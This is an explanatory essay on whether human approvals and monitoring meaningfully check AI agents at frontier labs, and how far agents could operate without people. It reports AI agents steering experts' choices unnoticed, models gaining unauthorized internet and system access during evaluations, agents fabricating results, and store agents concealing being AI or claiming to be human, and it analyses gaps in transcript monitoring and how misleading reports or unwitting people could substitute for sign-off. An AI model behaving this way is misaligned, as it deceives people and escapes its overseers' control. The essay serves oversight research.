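The new version requires the board and the trust to also approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers already create. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when the pressure to hurry would be greatest.

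The board can change all of this on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and some made the policy stricter, for instance by letting the trust request outside reviews. Still, with revisions this frequent, a particular approval requirement may not last for years.

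A law requiring every frontier developer to reserve the same decisions for people would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of doing so, at least among the companies it covered. It would help less against rivals in countries without such a law. Legislators would also have to define "large training run" and "new model" precisely enough that companies couldn't avoid the rule by relabeling their work, and update the definitions as training methods changed.

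## When a human approval is a real check

If the person who signs always agrees with what an AI agent proposes, the agent is making the decision in practice, even if the company reserves it for people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes this problem among human colleagues. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

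### Why a busy superior agrees

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

If the superior understands the projects, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate understands them, he recommends his favorite and she accepts, since it may well be good for her too and she has nothing better to suggest. If neither understands them, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

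Suppose a research head signs off on every project that goes ahead but has time to understand only one in ten of the decisions her agents prepare, while the agents understand nine in ten. She makes 10 percent of the decisions herself, and the agents effectively make 81 percent, which is nine-tenths of the rest. The other 9 percent, which neither she nor the agents understand, lead to nothing.

Agreeing so often can be sensible for her. If the agents' favorite is good for her 90 percent of the time, she ends up with a good project in about 83 percent of cases (0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9). If she refused everything she hadn't studied herself, she would get a good project in only 10 percent of cases.

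But the simple version of the model assumes that the subordinate's favorite project at worst brings the superior no benefit. That assumption fails for an AI agent with unintended goals, which might favor a project the company would badly want to avoid.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and both are common at AI companies. They also argue that close supervision has a drawback, because a subordinate whose ideas are often overruled puts less effort into finding good ones. Software presumably doesn't get discouraged, so checking an AI agent closely may have fewer drawbacks than checking an employee closely.

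### Information, time, competence and the power to refuse

For an approval to be a real check, the approver needs information that doesn't come only from the proposer, and enough time to use it. She also has to be able to recognize a bad proposal and to refuse it without facing consequences she can't bear.

A reviewer's expertise improves a check only if the reviewer has time to use it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals with different levels of data-science skill who used the same AI agent on a hiring test from a major US company. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. A manager who judged them by how much they completed would have penalized them.

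Experts can also be influenced without realizing it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In another study, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it.

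Long use of AI may weaken the skills an approver needs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended reliance on automation erodes people's critical judgment. It also finds that developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no tools to do so.

The burden of proof affects how easily a reviewer can refuse. A reviewer who may say "not yet" because the evidence is thin can refuse far more easily than one who must first show that the proposal is dangerous.

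### The 86 percent study

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested whether experts keep real authority when they work with an agent. Fifty analysts trained in causal inference (working out what caused an effect) evaluated an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour and then recommended whether to expand the program or end it.

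On the way, the analysts had to make four decisions with no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time | Differences between farms, after statistical adjustment |
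| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled in the program | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |

These choices mattered because each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the cooperative's board wanted to see a gain of about 3 to 4 percent (新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026).

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly favored the other option.

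In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time.

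The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the four coin flips strongly influenced the outcome through the choices they affected. In an exploratory analysis, using only the agent's assigned preferences correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the program, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. An approver who looks only at the final recommendation can therefore miss the decisions that largely produced it.

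Asking the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. IT之家 notes that more experience, education or self-rated expertise did not reliably protect them from this influence.

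Both options were defensible, so the analysts did not make a mistake by following the agent. They also seem to have done better work with it than the eleven analysts who chose to do the task without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI and 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. Because the analysts chose whether to use AI, it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the agent.

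The study has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, in a field new to the analysts. Nearly a third of the analysts had no more than two years of experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan for analyzing the results only after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, which a company normally wouldn't do.

An agent without such instructions can still have preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when asked on behalf of a user thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. If many teams rely on one model with such preferences, their agreement is weak evidence that they are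 right.

People can also follow an agent toward a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior choice, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. In financial decisions, these advisers shifted preferences toward inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, and most participants still called them helpful. The participants were making everyday choices, so professional reviewers might do better.

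Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The second idea could work well for approvals, because if an approver writes down what she expects to decide before she reads the agent's recommendation, the company can later see how often the agent changed her mind.

### How much of the agents' activity people review

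In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this account that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' sessions were escalated for human review.

Anthropic's monitoring system flags 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them, according to the company's August 2026 risk report. The system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the weekly total must be 50 to 100 million. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million overall (0.00005 to 0.0001 percent). The calculation covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

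More staff would help with the flagged transcripts but could not cover the rest. At ten minutes each, reading 100,000 transcripts a week would take about 400 people working full time. Reading all 50 to 100 million would take more than 200,000 people.

These shares alone don't show that the oversight is bad, because there might be little reason to read more if software reliably picked out the 50 most worrying transcripts. But nobody outside knows how reliable the selection is, and Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which software summarizes the flagged cases and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

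Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity. That is soon enough to find and fix a recurring fault, but such a review is not sign-off, because the agent has already finished the work.

A small team can also fall behind in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 cases that needed human review, a team that handled 50 a week would take almost two years to review them. A company would surely bring in more reviewers, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough in a severe incident.

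### From the first alarm to a stopped run

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report three delays separately: from an agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to the start of human review, and from the start of review to a remedy. When OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20, these took up to 15 minutes, 3 minutes and 2.5 hours. Nearly 90 percent of the total delay came after a person had started reviewing the case. Pistillo and colleagues read OpenAI's documents as saying that staff are supposed to dismiss an alarm as false or pause the agent within 30 minutes, but this run continued for five times as long.

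A delay at this stage may occur because the reviewer needs to work out what happened, is not allowed to stop an expensive run, or hesitates to stop one. More training would help reviewers work out what happened, and clear permission to pause a run before the facts are certain would help with the other two causes.

### A click, a committee and a bank officer

The four conditions give different results for three common kinds of approval.

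| | Clicking to approve a command | Release committee | Bank officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The command, but often not its effects | A report that an agent prepared | The bank's own records and a call to the customer |
| Time | Seconds | Days | Minutes for a payment, weeks for a loan |
| Competence | Usually enough for one command | High, though nobody knows every test | Knows fraud and credit, but not AI research |
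| Cost of refusing | Small, but repeated all day | A delayed release | Small for a payment, lost business for a loan |

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Reading 200 such requests a day, at half a minute each, would take an engineer 100 minutes. After weeks of harmless requests, she will probably start approving them without reading. Her approval is more likely to be a real check if the agent asks rarely, for instance only before it deletes data or spends money. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer modes in which software reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. This saves people's attention for unusual cases, but somebody has to define in advance which actions count as risky.

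A release committee has more time and expertise, but it may depend on agents for its information. Agents already help create safety tests and summarize and analyze the results. If an agent also drafts the report, agents will have influenced the committee's information at every stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well find errors that people overlook, but its review can't replace an independent one, because the assessment is about Claude models.

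Two outside reviews of that risk report illustrate the value of independent information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also had extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different sections, so access may not explain the difference between them. Still, a committee that can see raw test results is better able to disagree with a summary.

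Suppose an agent at an AI company prepares a $20 million payment to a new chip supplier. Before releasing the money, the bank officer can compare the payment with the account's history and call the company's finance chief on a number the bank already has. She doesn't need the agent's cooperation for either check, and she works for a separate organization that has its own reasons to want fraud stopped.

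But she is only checking whether the company authorized the payment, and if the finance chief confirms it on the agent's advice, she will probably release the money. With a loan, the bank has more reason to ask whether the purchase makes sense, because it loses money if the borrower can't repay. Even then, the bank is judging credit risk, so it could approve a loan for a data center whose models turn out to be dangerous, as long as it expected to be repaid.

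### Sampling and automated review

Having people review only a small share of the work can be a sensible use of their time. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 1,000 code changes. She could skim each one for 36 seconds or read 20 randomly chosen ones for half an hour each. If one change in ten has the same subtle fault, a sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one faulty change (1 − 0.9^20), and she is much more likely to recognize the fault in half an hour than in 36 seconds.

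But random sampling often misses rare events. If only one of the 1,000 changes is sabotaged, the sample has a 2 percent chance of including it. Software can examine every change. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. At ten minutes per transcript, the same search would have taken people about 40,000 working years.

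A search like this finds problems after they have happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic began a large review of past cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. The review found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, which earlier human approval of the tests had not prevented.

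Automated reviewers may also share blind spots with the agents they check, especially if both run on similar models. People who read only flagged work would never discover these blind spots. Human reviewers could therefore spend part of their time on a random sample of unflagged work, which would at least reveal faults that the software often misses.

### Testing approvers with planted errors

A low rejection rate may only mean that reviewers miss mistakes, so Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors and counting how many get past both the software and the people. For decisions reserved for people, the company would plant flawed proposals from agents and record how often the approvers overrule them.

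Other fields already test their reviewers with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, and face sanctions if they don't.

Apollo Research planted faults in this way when it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. OpenAI and Anthropic could start such tests with their routine reviews, where a planted error would be one case among many.

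The results of a test with planted errors would probably be too favorable, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. The company would have to count false alarms too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If a reviewer approved a flawed proposal, the company would need a safe way to withdraw it before anyone acted on it.

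Release committees are harder to test because they rarely make decisions. If a committee caught all five flawed proposals planted in a year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it caught all of 50 planted proposals, the upper limit would be about 6 percent. A committee could review old or invented cases to get to 50, but its members would know that no real release depended on their answer.

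## How much the remaining human steps slow AI development

Reviewing a proposal carefully takes longer than approving it at a glance. How much this slows AI development depends on what share of the total time the human steps take, and on whether something else would delay the work anyway.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as far as the other parts allow. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the part being sped up, and let that part become *s* times as fast. The whole then becomes *S* times as fast:

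*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose an experiment takes ten days because agents work on it for eight and a manager takes two to decide on the next step. If the agents become four times as fast, the experiment takes four days, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even if the agents' work took no time, the manager would still need two days, so the experiment could be at most 5 times as fast. In general, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the original time taken by the agents' work.

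Anthropic has measured this kind of waiting among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Waiting for human input took up 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Amdahl's law gives these speed-ups for a single session:

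| Change | *p* | *s* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude works infinitely fast | 0.2 | No limit | 1.25 |
| People answer twice as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Claude never has to wait | 0.8 | No limit | 5 |

By this calculation, halving the wait would help more than any improvement in Claude's speed. But the calculation assumes that employees run one session at a time, and they often run several.

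An employee might run five sessions, in each of which Claude works for 12 minutes and then needs 12 minutes of her attention. Attending to all five takes her an hour, so each session spends 12 minutes of every hour working and 48 waiting, which is the 80 percent in Anthropic's figure. Because she is busy the whole time, an infinitely fast Claude would not give her any more results per hour, although Amdahl's law predicts 1.25 times as many.

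Waiting can also be harmless, as when somebody leaves a session open overnight. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Sessions that never paused would also need far more compute, because a waiting agent uses hardly any. The fivefold figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for one session than to a forecast for the company.

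Still, other figures in the study support the view that attention is scarce. Non-technical employees would need about half their workweek to read everything their agents write. Staff now use 22 percent of their interactive sessions to manage other agents, up from 10 percent, and technical employees who don't manage people spend 16 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. The technology site The Decoder reports that human code review became the new bottleneck at Anthropic as agents took over the coding, which is what we would expect from Amdahl's law.

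### Can more AI work make up for scarce human work?

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but a team short of one kind can sometimes use more of another. For example, a researcher with no time to choose the best of ten ideas might let agents test all ten.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A taxi company with too few drivers gains nothing from extra cars, so its elasticity is close to zero. A household that can heat with either gas or electricity has a high one. A common formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, known as CES, is:

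*Y* = (*αR*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*N*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where σ = 1/(1 − *ρ*)

*Y* is output. In Epoch AI's version, *R* is remote work, which AI could do, and *N* is all other work. The share *α* sets the weight on remote work. For simplicity, let *Y*, *R* and *N* all equal 1 today.

An elasticity of 0.5 means that *ρ* is −1. If AI then multiplies remote work by *s* while other work stays the same, the formula becomes:

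*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *α*) + *α*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law with *α* in place of *p*. The two match only if people don't move from one kind of work to the other. Amdahl's own reasoning assumes that no amount of one task can replace another, which is an elasticity of zero, but that people can use the time they save for other tasks. Suppose a researcher spends half her day coding and half planning, and coding becomes instant. With an elasticity of zero, she doubles her output only if she spends the freed half day on planning. With an elasticity of 0.5, her output doubles even if she plans no more than before, because the extra code partly substitutes for more planning.

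Epoch AI's pessimistic lower limit for this value is 0.5, which economists often use for food and other goods because other goods can't replace food. A review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labor suggests a value of about 4, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish lower estimates. Epoch AI also fitted the formula to US data that include the pandemic and got 12.9, but warns that this number should be taken "with a huge grain of salt".

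The next table applies these values to a hypothetical case in which AI can do half the work and increases the amount of that work a hundredfold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Basis | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | 2 times |
| 1 | Dividing line between the two patterns | 10 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled labor | 41 times |
| 12.9 | Fit to US data | 48 times |

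If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of AI work can raise. Whether it is 4 or 12.9 makes little difference. In Epoch AI's scenarios for the US economy, automating remote work about doubles output with an elasticity of 0.5, even when half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. With an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold.

Epoch AI considers the higher values more likely, mainly because US output fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers switched to working from home. But it acknowledges that many office jobs may simply have been doable remotely all along. AI could do a great deal under either explanation, so Epoch AI's conclusion is the same, but the difference matters for the AI development loop. If on-site work is a small share of the total but nothing can replace it, a company can automate nearly everything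 else and still have to stop when a pump fails.

All of these estimates concern the whole economy, where customers can switch between products. A patient may accept a video call with a doctor, but extra data analyses can't replace the electricity a training run needs. Within AI research, the elasticity probably also varies by task. More agent work can replace some human debugging but not a signature that a company's rules require.

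### The argument for rapid acceleration

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent a dramatic acceleration in AI development. The group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on better software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips and buildings take years.

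The argument rests on a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems. Good ideas also become harder to find, which works against this loop. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these effects with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each software improvement then adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and gradually fades if *r* is below 1.

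Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using averages from these areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second would take about 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

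These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range includes values of *r* below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The calculation starts once AI does all of the research, so it doesn't measure how much the remaining human steps would slow progress before then.

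For that earlier period, Chan and colleagues cite Davidson and others' model of both software and hardware research. In it, sufficiently fast automation could in principle set off an explosion despite bottlenecks. Amdahl's law helps to explain how, since the maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 50 times if people's share of the original work falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. Human steps therefore slow a company less if their share keeps shrinking while the agents get faster.

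This works for tasks that people do because agents aren't yet good enough, but not for approvals that a law or company rule reserves for people, since better agents don't remove the rule. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress, so their conclusion about these tasks is a possibility, not a forecast.

### Training time and compute

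Chan and colleagues are less confident about steps that take a long time no matter how good the researchers are. The most important seems to be the training run, which can take three months or more. A developer can avoid some runs by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training. More efficient methods can shorten the rest, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

As a simplified example of how training time and human approvals interact, suppose a new model takes 300 days: 200 days of research and engineering, a 90-day training run, and 10 days in which everything waits for approval.

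| Case | Research | Training | Approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 days | 90 days | 10 days | 300 days | 1 |
| Research ten times as fast | 20 | 90 | 10 | 120 | 2.5 |
| The same, without approvals | 20 | 90 | 0 | 110 | 2.7 |
| Faster research and a shorter run | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| The same, without approvals | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 6 |

Dropping the ten days of review makes development 9 percent faster with a 90-day run and 20 percent faster with a 30-day run. As the other steps get faster, review takes up a larger share of development time, and the temptation to drop it grows. Real companies can reduce the delay by overlapping steps, such as by reviewing the safety plans for a run while engineers prepare it.

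Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That would multiply mental work by 900, but the researchers expected progress to become only 2 to 20 times as fast, mostly because experiments would still take time to run. Under Amdahl's law, a 900-fold speedup in mental work would produce that range if mental work takes between 50 and 95 percent of research time today.

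One of five researchers interviewed in March 2024 said experiments were already waiting for chips. Abundant AI labor could use those chips better by choosing experiments more carefully, catching subtle bugs and stopping failed runs early. It could also replace large experiments with many small ones, though some methods work only at large scale. For example, one researcher said that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 or GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Five people can't represent the whole field, but whether compute will limit progress is still an open question, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. It might if researchers learn to predict large-scale results from small tests.

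In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, from the idea to the finished text. None met the standard of a leading conference. The agents had one Nvidia A6000 chip for the main experiments. The researchers then repeated all the topics that needed such a chip on an H100, which is much more powerful, and ruled out compute as the bottleneck. This could be read as evidence that compute matters less.

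The agents' problem was poor experimental work. Some papers contained invented results, some relied on one small dataset, and some left out parts of the planned experiment. Kimi Code was the worst of the three agents at reporting results accurately, with 77 percent of its papers containing numbers that didn't match its own output files, compared with 5 percent for OpenAI's Codex. A faster chip wouldn't stop an agent from making up results. The study also used older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and even an H100 is only one chip, so it can't show whether skilled agents at a frontier company would need more compute. They might well need more, because they would have more good ideas to test.

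### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that institutions will limit the pace of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organizations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them.

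This argument applies better to hospitals or banks than to AI companies, which can give a new model to their own researchers the day it is ready. But slow adoption could still affect AI development. If customers take years to find profitable uses for AI, developers have less revenue to spend on the next round of compute and depend more on investors.

Later exchanges narrowed the disagreement. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own research, agreed that sufficiently powerful general AI would not behave like a normal technology, but they still disagreed about how soon it might arrive. Chan and colleagues concede, from the other side, that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulatory compliance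 all take time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most direct evidence so far of how fast AI research is speeding up inside a frontier company. From August to October, a small team examined data on Anthropic's models, compute and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the assessment estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

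The doubling is a rough estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about four fifths of it. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. By Amdahl's law, this would require AI to have sped up at least 44 percent of the original work, because even doing a smaller share instantly would not save enough time.

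The gain is much smaller than the growth in code. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in October that commits (saved sets of code changes) by Anthropic's software engineers had increased fivefold in six months. The two figures cover different periods, and some of the extra code probably has little value, but the gap is consistent with other steps slowing overall progress.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, while Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is the bottleneck. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be right if Anthropic can reduce how much human attention the work needs. It could let Claude ask fewer questions, give it standing permission for more actions, or have another agent answer in place of an employee. Each change would shorten the wait without new hardware, but would also remove a chance for a person to notice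 a mistake.

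## How far a digital agent could get without people

An AI company can let its agents check with people less often, but people still repair its machines, sign its contracts and pay its electricity bill. How far an agent could get without them depends on what could do that work instead.

An agent has three possible substitutes for a person who knowingly cooperates. It could pay for a service that anyone can buy. It could use a standing permission, which is an approval given in advance for a whole type of action. Or it could rely on an unwitting person, who does a normal job or signs a normal form without knowing that an agent is behind it or that the agent has exceeded its instructions.

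### What an agent could obtain at each step

The table estimates whether each of these could supply the human part of the nine steps in the development loop.

| Step | Presence needed | Sign-off needed | Money | Standing permission | Unwitting person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Thousands of workers, for years | Utilities, permit offices | Pays for the work but not the permits | No | Workers, but hardly the officials |
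| Purchase or rental | None | Account holder, provider | Small orders | Up to a spending limit | Provider's staff, for small orders |
| Data | Hardly any | Owners of licensed data | Yes | Yes | Paid raters and writers |
| Experiments | Hardware repairs | Rarely | Rented chips | Yes | Technicians |
| Main training run | Hardware repairs | Senior staff | Small models only | Small runs only | Technicians; leaders who trust a misleading report |
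| Later training | Hardware repairs | Senior staff, for some runs | Rented chips | Smaller runs | Technicians; leaders who trust a misleading report |
| Testing | Laboratory trials only | Ethics boards, for trials with people | Most tests | Yes | Outside testers |
| Release decision | None | Company leaders | No | Minor updates | Leaders who trust a misleading report |
| Operation | Repairs, power, cooling | Whoever controls the budget | Yes, while it lasts | Yes | Technicians, utility staff, customers |

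The sign-offs for training and release apply inside a company, so an agent outside any company doesn't need a research head's approval to train or deploy a model. It does need suppliers who will sell to it and somebody's account to pay from.

At small scale, an agent could probably find a substitute for the human part of every step except the first, which it can skip by renting existing chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, however, a frontier training run uses the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and no provider would rent that many to a customer it had never met.

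### What happened when agents hired people

Since 2025, Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has been testing how well agents run real businesses while people do the physical work. The first business was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic describes as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

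The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The agent had a newer model and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so the chief executive was a poor check on the first agent.

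People were still essential to the shop. They delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and the agent had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. People also stopped it from making bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract on the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

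In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco store and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna posted job ads, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them (daily.dev, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*).

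Luna was better at recruiting staff than at managing them. It made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. In August it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). When a reporter visited the following month, the store had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

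Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems. Its manager, an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It did this through paperwork, with a real company behind it. But about a month after opening, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the spending was on setup, so one month doesn't show whether the café could make a profit.

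Mona made some obvious ordering mistakes, such as buying 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and sometimes failing to order bread in time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs Mona ordered for a kitchen with no stove. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Luna's forgotten policy looks like the same kind of failure. Both agents persuaded people to work for them without much difficulty, but couldn't keep track of a simple business for more than a few weeks.

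### Marketplaces for human labor

An agent can also hire people for single errands. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. Workers receive cryptocurrency when the job is done, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Semafor counted more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to bring more.

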